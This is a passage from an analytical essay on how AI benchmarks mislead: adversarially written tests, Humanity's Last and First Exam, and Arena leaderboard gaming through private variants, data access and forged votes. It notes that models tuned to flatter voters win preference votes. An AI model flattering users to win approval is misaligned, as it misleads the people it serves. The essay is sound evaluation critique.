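Some of the practice clearly carried over. Qwen gained almost 10 points on MATH, far more than chance would explain. But similar practice gave Llama only about 1 point, and neither model's gain on GSM8K was larger than its standard error. The large gains in algebra and geometry may come partly from learning to present answers properly, which the training also rewarded. Practice on algebra didn't help with ARC-style puzzles.

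How quickly a model improves on practice problems is a poor guide to how much it will improve on others. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), a model that practiced one kind of problem at a time improved faster during training than one that practiced combinations of several kinds. But its gains were mostly limited to the kinds it had practiced, and the model trained on combinations did better on outside tests.

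Practice on one version of a test does not always help a model with a harder version. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added condition, such as a further price cut after 25 minutes of a phone call. It got slightly better at other questions with one added condition, but worse at questions with two. GPT-3.5, by contrast, had improved on DyVal's hardest level after practicing on easier ones. This may be because DyVal's harder problems mostly require more of the same steps, while an extra condition in a word problem can require a new kind of step, such as applying a discount.

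Mirzadeh and colleagues also added details that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In a question about how many kiwis somebody had picked in total, they mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted them. Phi-3-mini scored 81% on ordinary generated questions and 18% on these. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the best models of 2024, fell from 93% to 77%.

Since then, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) has tested newer models on altered versions of the same 100 problems. The stronger models did well on most changes to format and wording, but much worse on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response was to say that there was no answer. Putting new numbers into the old templates would not have exposed that weakness.

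Designers need a way to decide whether two families are different enough. For its games in ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation asked whether one program that solves two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. Two versions of the pen-and-notebook problem would fail this test, because the program that solves one also solves the other.

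A low score on an unfamiliar family may only mean that its problems are harder, so evaluators should compare several models on both the unfamiliar family and the public one. If two models each score 50% on the unfamiliar family but one leads by 20 points on the public family, that lead probably comes from practice specific to the public problems, and a buyer with a different kind of problem should give it little weight. The comparison works only while the second family stays unfamiliar. Once its problems are public, developers can build a generator for them too.

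## Questions written to defeat current models

People can look for questions that the best current model gets wrong, and keep looking as models improve, whereas a generator can produce only the kinds of problem its designer thought of. A test built by people in this way starts out hard, so it should take longer to saturate. But the questions depend on which model the writers were trying to defeat, and that model's score is unfairly low.

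### How the loop works

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used a task called natural language inference. The model reads a short passage and a statement, then decides whether the passage makes the statement definitely true, definitely false or neither. Guessing scores about 33%. They ran three rounds, each with five steps:

1. A paid writer receives a passage and one of the three labels, and writes a statement that fits the label.
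2. The current model answers immediately. If it is right, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones.
3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label. When they don't both agree with the writer, a third person breaks the tie.
4. The researchers build a new test set entirely from verified errors, and put the rest of the material into a training set.
5. They train a stronger model on the new training set and older data, and start again with that model.

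In one example, the passage mentioned a journalist's assassination, and the writer stated that another person "laid waste to" him. The right answer was "definitely true", but the model chose "neither". The writer guessed that the model hadn't learned the idiom.

| Round | Model in the loop | Statements that were verified errors | Average tries per passage | Average time per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
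| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | RoBERTa, retrained | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 seconds |

BERT and RoBERTa were leading language models of the time, and RoBERTa was the stronger. The third round added passages from news, fiction and other sources, which probably explains why the error rate rose slightly. The error rate kept falling on Wikipedia passages, which all three rounds used.

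Training on the new data raised RoBERTa's score on the three test sets combined from 31% to 54%, but some of that gain may not reflect better reading. A version of RoBERTa that saw the statements without the passages scored 46% on the second round's test and 43% on the third's, only slightly below the full model's 49% and 44%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the tests were extremely hard. The small gap also suggests that much of the full model's advantage over guessing could have come from patterns in how people wrote the statements.

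Nie and colleagues also reserved some writers for the test set, so that models could not learn those writers' habits in training. Before RoBERTa trained on the new data, it scored about the same on the reserved writers' statements (31.4%) as on the whole test (31.1%). Afterward it scored 49.7% on the reserved writers' statements and 53.7% on the whole test. BERT showed almost the same shift. A gain of about 4 points from learning particular writers' habits is benchmark gaming, though Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible.

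### "Beat the AI" and Dynabench

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) applied the method to reading comprehension, where each answer is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three models, without retraining the models in between. Writers succeeded on 59% of attempts against BiDAF (the weakest model), 47% against BERT and 44% against RoBERTa. Producing a batch of up to five successful questions took about 9 minutes against BiDAF, 12 against BERT and 11 against RoBERTa.

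Stronger models also led to questions that people found harder to answer. Bartolo and colleagues had three other people answer each question in the evaluation sets, and discarded the question if none of them matched the writer's answer. They discarded 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. The whole project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question.

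In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put the loop on a public website run by Facebook's AI researchers. People tried to fool a current model on four tasks: language inference, question answering, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. Others checked the results and confirmed that the model was wrong on between 33% and 44% of the examples, depending on the task.

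The hate speech project gives the best evidence that the loop can improve a model. In each of four rounds, trained analysts wrote examples that fooled the current model, and the researchers then retrained it. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a set of diagnostic tests that other researchers had written, so it had learned more than the analysts' habits.

Cost was the main practical objection. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with 50 and 64 cents per example in two ordinary collections of the same kind. Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models improved, and thought expert linguists would become essential because ordinary workers would find too few errors. They hoped the tests would last long enough to justify the expense.

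The engineering consortium MLCommons later took over Dynabench. The best-known recent tests of this kind, Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam, came from separate projects.

### Why progress can stall after three rounds

Nie and colleagues hoped that the loop could continue forever, with each round producing a better model and a harder test. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied mathematically whether it would. Their basic model makes these assumptions:

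- Developers can always train a model that gets at most a small share ε of the current test wrong.
- Writers can find a random sample of all the questions that the model gets wrong.
- The next test mixes the original questions with the errors of every earlier model, in equal parts.
- The final system answers by majority vote among all the models trained so far.
- Every question has a correct answer that some model could learn.

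If ε were zero, three rounds would be enough. Each new model would correctly answer everything its predecessors had missed, so no two models would share a mistake, and at least two of the three would be right on every question.

Suppose that ε is 2% and that there are a million possible questions. The first model misses at most 20,000 of them. Half of the second test consists of the first model's errors. If the second model fails on at most 2% of the whole test, it fails on at most 4% of that half, so the two models share at most 4% of 20,000 errors, or 800. By the same reasoning, the third model shares at most 1,200 errors with the first and 2,400 with the second. The vote is wrong only when at least two models are wrong, which happens on at most 4,400 questions. In general, the vote's error rate is at most 11ε² when the original test is representative of all the questions.

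More rounds may not reduce the errors much further. Suppose each model misses 10,000 questions, made up of the same 100 every time and 9,900 that no earlier model missed. Those 100 are only 1% of the errors the writers find in any round. The next model can therefore miss all of them again, along with 1% of the original questions, and still get only 1% of the new test wrong, within the 2% allowed. It can correct its predecessors' other mistakes while missing questions they answered correctly. This could continue for about 100 rounds, and the vote would still get the same 100 questions wrong.

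Shirali and colleagues prove that something similar can happen over any number of rounds and any way of mixing the questions. The loop can't guarantee an error rate below ε²/8, which is 50 questions in a million here. This is a worst case, and 50 is far below 4,400, so further rounds may still help in practice.

A more complicated design makes the guaranteed error rate proportional to ε³ instead of ε². The organizers run the three-round loop, treat the resulting vote as a single model, and have writers look for its errors. They add those errors to the starting questions and run the whole loop again, then do so once more. The final answer is a vote among the three votes. This design requires nine consecutive rounds of writing. Adding another layer would take 27, and the longest study that Shirali and colleagues knew of had 20.

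They also simulated the basic loop, using CIFAR-10 images and pairs of sentences from an inference test. They kept only examples that a first model had classified correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. In place of the writers, a program gave more weight to examples that earlier models had missed. In 100 runs on images and 50 on sentences, the vote's average error leveled off above zero. The runs that most resembled the theoretical bad case early on tended to end with more errors. The models were tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters.

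Several of the assumptions fit today's language models poorly. In the theory, each model learns only from the benchmark's questions, and ε stays the same from round to round. Companies now train on far more data from elsewhere, so a new model can be much better for reasons unrelated to the loop. Leaderboards usually rank single models, not votes among all past ones. Finding a random sample of a strong model's errors is even less realistic than it was in 2022, because noticing an error may take a specialist.

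The theory's result about faulty answers carries over better. If the answers to some questions are effectively random, no model can learn them, so these questions keep appearing among models' errors. Shirali and colleagues prove that such questions can grow from a small part of the original material to a substantial part of the test. Human checking slows this growth but doesn't stop it if checkers miss some faulty questions.

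### Why the model in the loop scores too low

Writing questions to defeat current models may help developers build better ones, but the resulting scores can mislead buyers who compare models. Suppose writers have 1,000 candidate questions, and models A and B each answer 800 correctly. Both get the same 700 right and the same 100 wrong, and each gets another 100 right that the other misses. If the writers keep only the 200 questions that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If they use B instead, the scores are reversed. The models did equally well on the full set, so the ranking depends entirely on which model the writers used to select questions.

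Keeping every question that either model gets wrong makes the comparison between A and B fair. Each model correctly answers 100 of these 300 questions, or 33%. But a third model, C, may have an advantage. Suppose C also correctly answers 800 of the original questions, and shares 100 errors with A and 100 with B, including 60 that all three miss. C then gets 140 of the 300 wrong and scores 53%.

Adversarial NLI shows this effect in real models. The table gives scores for BERT, RoBERTa and a third model, XLNet, after all three had trained on the same language inference data:

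| Test | Model in the loop | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, an ordinary test | None | 86.0% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| Round 1 | BERT | 57.4% | 67.6% | 73.8% |
| Round 2 | RoBERTa | 48.3% | 50.7% | 48.9% |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa | 43.5% | 48.3% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa leads on the ordinary test and on the questions written against BERT, but falls behind XLNet on those written against RoBERTa. The later rounds are harder for every model, but that alone would shrink RoBERTa's lead, not reverse it. Chance is unlikely to explain the 10-point swing from RoBERTa's 6.2-point lead in round 1 to XLNet's 3.9-point lead in round 3, though XLNet's lead could be partly luck because round 3 had only 1,200 questions.

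Bartolo and colleagues found a similar reversal. After training on all their data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 55% to 52% on questions written to defeat BERT, but BERT was slightly ahead, 43% to 42%, on those written to defeat RoBERTa.

They also measured how much of a model's failure was accidental. By design, each model scored 0% on the questions that had defeated it. Ten new copies of each model, trained on the same data with only the random starting values and the order of the examples changed, averaged between 12% and 19% on those questions. A new model can therefore beat the one the questions were written against by more than 10 points without being any better.

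Writing questions to defeat current models gives developers a new way to gain an advantage. A company that keeps its model out of the question-writing process, for example by releasing it just after the writers finish, avoids a penalty that its competitors face.

Shirali and colleagues cite two critiques of this approach. Bowman and Dahl (2021) worried that writers would concentrate on odd examples that fool models and leave out easier cases that a good test still needs. Phang and colleagues (2022) warned in the title of their paper that adversarial tests are more challenging but "may not be fair".

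Kiela and colleagues accept that both problems are real risks. To reduce them, they recommend using several different kinds of model when collecting questions, and testing new models on every past round as well as on good ordinary tests. They say results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically between models. That is a fair description of the scores, but the differences were large enough to change the ranking. They concede that nobody can guarantee fairness to models that don't exist yet, though they think a varied group of strong models is a reasonable stand-in.

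### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of filter to expert knowledge. Academics wrote questions in mathematics, science and the humanities, and the organizers rejected any that leading AI models could already answer. The models failed to answer 13,000 of the 70,000 questions tried on them, according to The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*. Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose the best of these. Scale AI, which created the exam with the Center for AI Safety, lists 2,500 questions in the final public version and keeps a private set of similar difficulty.

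When the test was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8% (University of Sydney, 2026). These scores are a poor measure of how much the models knew, because the organizers had already removed every question that the models used as filters could answer. By The Decoder's count, they removed about 57,000 of the 70,000 questions, or 81%.

Scores then rose quickly. In February 2025, OpenAI's deep research, which can search the web, reached 26% (McKenna, 2025, *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam*). On May 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Scale AI's results with 46.4%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 44.3%, Muse Spark with 40.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 36.2%, according to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now.

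Part of the early rise may have come from the filter. Any model released after the organizers chose the questions has an advantage over the models used to filter them, just as the retrained copies did in "Beat the AI". That might explain the first several points, but hardly a rise from 3% to 46%. Leaked answers could also have helped, since most of the questions are public. Comparing each model's scores on the public and private questions would show how much they did.

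The filter also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 2% of the 70,000 questions, or 1,400, had wrong keys, and the models were marked wrong on all of them. Those 1,400 would make up almost 11% of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter. Reviewers would catch some, but they would start with a much higher error rate than in the questions the academics submitted.

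*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. If the rest of the exam were similar, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 84%. Other subjects may have fewer errors, though, because the reviewed questions were all text questions that required several steps of reasoning. The organizers have since launched HLE-Rolling, a version that they regularly correct and extend with new questions.

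### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google DeepMind used a much weaker filter to find easy questions that models sometimes get wrong (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). The researchers started with the kinds of mistake that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They tried each question four times on five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. A question qualified if any model got it wrong even once. It also had to be simple, familiar and surprising for a leading model to fail.

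A question could pass this filter because of a single slip. If all five models answered a question correctly 98% of the time, and their errors were independent, there would be a 33% chance of at least one error in 20 attempts. The filter therefore keeps many questions that leading models can nearly always answer.

The final exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and the variations.

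A stricter scoring rule can separate models whose ordinary scores are nearly equal. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers all right only 89% of the time, so small differences in accuracy grow. The top five models were within about 2 points of each other on single tries but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on consistency. With only 136 families, a consistency score near 86% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the order of close competitors is uncertain.

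GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%. It was not one of the five models used to choose the questions, but the choice of those five could still have affected its rank. Two were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the exam may contain more questions that expose weaknesses of Gemini and Claude models than of OpenAI's. If newer Gemini and Claude models share some of those weaknesses, OpenAI's models have an advantage. Kelly and colleagues could check this by recalculating the ranking without the questions that only Google's or only Anthropic's models had failed.

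The scores also don't measure how often a model fails at easy tasks in everyday use. The researchers looked for questions that had caused at least one error, so the failure rate on ordinary easy questions should be lower. 73% of the wrong answers were to questions about visual perception, so the ranking may be a poor guide for someone who uses a model only for text.

Google DeepMind has published about a fifth of the questions and kept the rest private. It is also running a three-week public contest, with $50,000 in prizes, to find more tasks that leading models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If those tasks become part of a later test, its fairness will again depend on which models the contestants tried to defeat.

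## Leaderboards built on public votes

On Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, visitors ask whatever they like and vote for the better of two answers. Arena therefore doesn't need people to write a set of questions and check the answer key, as Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam did. Its ratings measure what voters prefer, so a developer can win votes without building a better model.

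### How votes become ratings

The site's earlier names were Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Arena's *FAQ* describes how an ordinary comparison, called a battle, affects the rankings:

1. A visitor types a question or a request.
2. Two models answer it side by side, without their names.
3. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie.
4. The site reveals the names. Votes cast after that don't count toward the rankings.
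5. Software adds the result to the earlier ones and estimates a rating for every model.

Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says in *$100M in eight months* that visitors had cast more than 82 million votes by the summer of 2026.

Ranking models by their share of wins would favor those that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a positive strength π and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

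P = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. Arena reports them on a scale borrowed from chess, where a rating R is 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant. In terms of ratings, the formula is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win 64% of its battles against the lower-rated model, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%. The method can also compare models that have never been paired. If A is 100 points ahead of B and B is 100 points ahead of C, A should beat C 76% of the time.

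Luck affects a rating most when the model has few votes. After n votes, the rating's standard error is about 347/√n points if the opponents are equally good and there are no ties. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard.

### Meta's 27 private versions

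*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. It combines records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models in Arena. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its competitors.

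"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers were testing many unreleased models on Arena under code names. To identify the makers, the researchers collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had built them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. None of the private models came from an academic laboratory.

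Singh and colleagues call this an undisclosed policy. Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many as the site had room for. Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, announced that developers could test models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. But Arena later promised to state explicitly that a developer may test several versions of a model, so the earlier rules had evidently left this unclear.

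Arena publishes scores only for models that the public can use. Arena, then called LMArena, explained in a post that this lets people try the models and check the results. But under this policy, a developer can test 27 versions, release the one with the best score, and leave no public record of the other 26.

### How much the best of 27 gains from luck

Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and each receives 3,000 votes. Their ratings will still differ by chance, with a standard error of 6.3 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be, on average, about two standard errors above the true value, so the version the developer chooses will look about 13 points better than it is. This is a form of adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even if no voter sees the same question twice.

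A 13-point lead means winning only 52% of battles, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close. With 1,000 votes per version, the gain would be about 22 points.

More versions add little to the expected gain, which is roughly proportional to √(log M / n), where M is the number of versions and n is the number of votes for each. Going from 25 versions to 50 raises the gain by only about 14%, while quadrupling the votes for each version halves it.

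Singh and colleagues reported a much larger effect from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. One summary in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's case, adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions.

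In Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, 50 versions with 3,000 votes produced a gain of about 11 points. The formula above gives 14 points without ties, and ties reduce the effect of luck, so Arena's estimate is plausible.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped. Each margin was about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a developer who can hide the lower score still benefits from the luck. With margins that wide, choosing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average.

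Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

### What fresh votes can correct

Arena argues that the error soon disappears because a released model keeps receiving votes. Those votes come after the developer has chosen which model to release, so chance is as likely to make them too unfavorable as too favorable. How quickly the new votes correct the rating depends on whether Arena also keeps the earlier votes.

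If Arena bases the rating only on fresh votes, the bias disappears immediately, but the rating is less certain until enough of them arrive. If it combines fresh votes with the original 3,000, the 13-point advantage falls to about 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to about 1 point after roughly 27,000.

Before the dispute, Arena could list a model once it had 2,000 votes, even if they all came from private testing. It then promised that, only if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 more votes after release. A developer that tested ten equally good versions, with 3,000 votes each, would still gain an advantage of about 10 points.

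The rule is now broader but less specific. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, applies a "preliminary" label to any released model that was tested anonymously, until it has "enough" fresh votes. The rule doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether the earlier votes still count.

New votes can't remove a version's advantage if voters really do prefer it. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 15 points, and luck adds a standard error of 6.3 points. The top-scoring version will, on average, score about 33 points higher than a typical one. About 28 of those points reflect voters' real preference, and the other 5 are luck.

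Arena considers those 28 points a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is fair if voters like the version because it is more accurate or useful, but if they like it for flattering them, the developer has gamed the benchmark even though every vote was honest.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison says he would like to see how many versions a company tested and how each one scored. He says this would help readers tell a family of models that scores well throughout from one chosen to fit the voters' taste. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and also limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Under its current policy, Arena still allows several versions and shares their results privately.

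### Who receives the voters' questions

Every battle sends a visitor's question to two models, and a developer that runs its own model also receives the question. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about the definition of "open", since Singh and colleagues' two open categories add up to 38.6%.

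The unequal shares had several causes. Single models from OpenAI and Google took part in as many as 34% of battles on their busiest days, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. Private versions also bring in more questions, and Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one version to three. Developers whose models ran on somebody else's servers could often get no more than 20% of the data from their own battles.

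Arena now weights the votes so that showing one model more often doesn't bias the ratings, but that model's developer still collects the extra questions and can train on them.

Old questions are useful for training partly because visitors repeat them. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions Cohere received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025, or 9% including close paraphrases. The other 91% were not repeated, but a developer could still learn from them what kinds of request to expect.

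To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy had the same amount of training, but a different share of the examples came from Arena battles. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
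|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The study's headline gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%, a rise of 26.4 percentage points. On Arena's scale, that rise would move a model from about 205 points behind Llama-3.1-8B to level with it.

Arena replied that this result is not reliable evidence about its own ratings, because ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. However, a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena conversations, and Singh and colleagues did not test the three copies with human voters.

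The experiment also doesn't settle whether the gain came from gaming. Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the improvement was specific to Arena. But practice in answering people's requests could make a model more useful without raising its score on a multiple-choice test. A better check would have people from outside Arena compare the three copies on their own requests. If they also preferred the copy trained on the most Arena data, at least some of the improvement would be real.

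### Models that stop playing

Arena also stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost disappeared from battles, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. The removals affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models.

A removed model keeps its rating, which may go out of date as visitors' questions change. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of question and only 20% of the time on another. Ignoring ties, D would be rated 382 points below B if all the questions were of the first kind, and 35 points below if the two kinds were equally common. If Arena retired D before the second kind became common, D's rating would be far too low. In the full four-model simulation, removing D also changed the order of the other models.

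The share of Arena's questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a strong multilingual model that left the leaderboard early would probably have too low a rating. But Singh and colleagues chose the win rates in their simulation, so it can't show how far off the real ratings are.

Removals can also break the links between models. Votes can't place two unconnected groups of models on one scale, just as scores can't link two sets of questions without an anchor. In a second simulation, with seven models and few links between them, the method ranked four in the wrong order. Arena has since started a public list of retired models, which makes the removals easier to study.

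### Llama 4 and the voters' taste

In April 2025, soon after its private tests, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and took second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because Maverick seemed worse than some of the models ranked below it. Meta had entered a different version from the one it released, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality".

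Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. The Arena version tended to give long, chatty answers with many emojis. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

This fits Yann LeCun's later account that Meta had used different models for different benchmarks. The public evidence doesn't establish whether Meta had picked the customized version from the 27, so this case doesn't show what private testing can achieve. The main problem was that anyone who chose Maverick because of its ranking got a different model from the one the voters had liked.

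Arena has since tightened its rules. A developer that wants a score published before a model's general release must now confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

The April 2026 policy still let developers choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A developer could have used the prompt to request the kind of answer voters like, without changing the model itself. A later version of the policy no longer mentions this option.

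Voters' taste matters so much because they often can't check whether an answer is right. Someone who asks about a tax rule may not know which of two answers is correct, but can see that one has clear headings and covers more points. Willison observes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better. Flattery can help too. If a visitor asks whether a short story is ready for publication, a reply that praises it may beat one that points out a plot hole.

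Some experienced users' impressions don't match the rankings. Willison's preferred model in April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranked 20th. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a similar experience with Claude 3.5 and also noticed small models with little knowledge of the world near the top. These are only two people's opinions, and they may use models for different things than most voters do.

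### What style control corrects

Arena's main correction for voters' taste is called style control. It adds the style of the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + b × d)/400)).

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's is, and b is how many rating points each unit of that difference is worth to voters. Arena estimates b and the ratings together from the votes. It measures each answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists, with a separate b for each, and length has the largest effect.

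Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their battles, which would normally put it 70 points ahead. If 35 of those points come from voters' preference for A's longer answers, style control reduces its lead to 35 points. A would then be expected to win 55% of the time when both models' answers are the same length.

The method can separate a model's style from its quality because each model's answers vary in length from question to question. If models generally win more often when their answers are longer, the formula attributes the difference to length.

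However, a longer answer may be better because it contains more useful information, such as an exception that the opposing model missed. If voters prefer it for that reason, style control wrongly subtracts some of the credit. The formula also uses the same b for every question, although voters may want a long answer when they ask for a travel plan but not when they ask how to spell a word.

Style control can't correct for qualities that Arena doesn't measure, such as flattery, a confident tone and emojis, which barely change an answer's length or formatting. When Meta's customized version of Llama 4 came second in the ordinary ranking, it was fifth with style control, still far above the released version, which came 32nd. The two versions may have differed in other ways, but length and formatting seem to explain only a small part of the gap.

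Arena could add more features to the formula, such as a score for flattery. But it would need a reliable way to measure flattery, and developers could look for other traits that voters like and the formula leaves out.

### Forged votes

People can also vote dishonestly. Arena hides the models' names to prevent this, but their answers have recognizable patterns. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline copy of the arena, they needed roughly a thousand votes to change the ranking.

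In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min and colleagues (2025) raised a model's ranking in simulations by adding only hundreds of new votes to about 1.7 million real ones. Their most efficient attacks also used battles in which the favored model didn't appear. The formula estimates all the ratings together, so a vote against a close competitor can raise the favored model's rank.

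A simple calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose a model has won 5,000 of 10,000 battles against equally good opponents. Adding 300 forged wins would raise its rating by 400 × log₁₀(5,300/5,000), or about 10 points. A newer model that had won half of its 3,000 battles would need only 90 forged wins for the same gain.

Finding those battles is harder, because visitors can't choose which anonymous models they get. If the favored model appears in 3.3% of battles, collecting 300 forged wins takes about 9,000 battles. At 34%, it takes fewer than 900. The models that Arena shows most often are therefore the easiest to promote this way, unless they already have so many votes that 300 more make little difference.

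Singh and colleagues list Arena's defenses, including bot detection, limits on votes from one internet address, and checks for suspicious voting patterns. These make a large automated attack more expensive but are probably less effective against a few hundred people who each vote a few times, such as a company's employees. Singh and colleagues also note that Arena tells developers when testing begins and which code names their models have, which could make such voting easier to organize.

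None of this shows how much forgery takes place. Arena removes suspicious votes from the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues could not investigate the question.

### A business that ranks its customers

Arena now makes its money from the industry it ranks. In September 2025, it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its visitors' feedback. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that annualized revenue, the amount Arena would earn in a year at its current rate, rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. Customers pay by usage, so revenue could also fall quickly.

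On October 8, 2026, Arena announced that it had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena has a conflict of interest, but there is no public evidence that paying customers get better ratings. It has an incentive to protect its reputation, since developers would have little reason to advertise a ranking that nobody trusted. It has published its rating software and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of the calculation, but they can't see the scores of model versions that developers tested and never released.

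Money could affect the rankings without anyone changing a score. A company can buy detailed analyses of what visitors like and use them to tune its next model, but a university laboratory may not be able to afford them. Singh and colleagues found that unequal shares of free data give some developers an advantage, and paid analyses would extend it.

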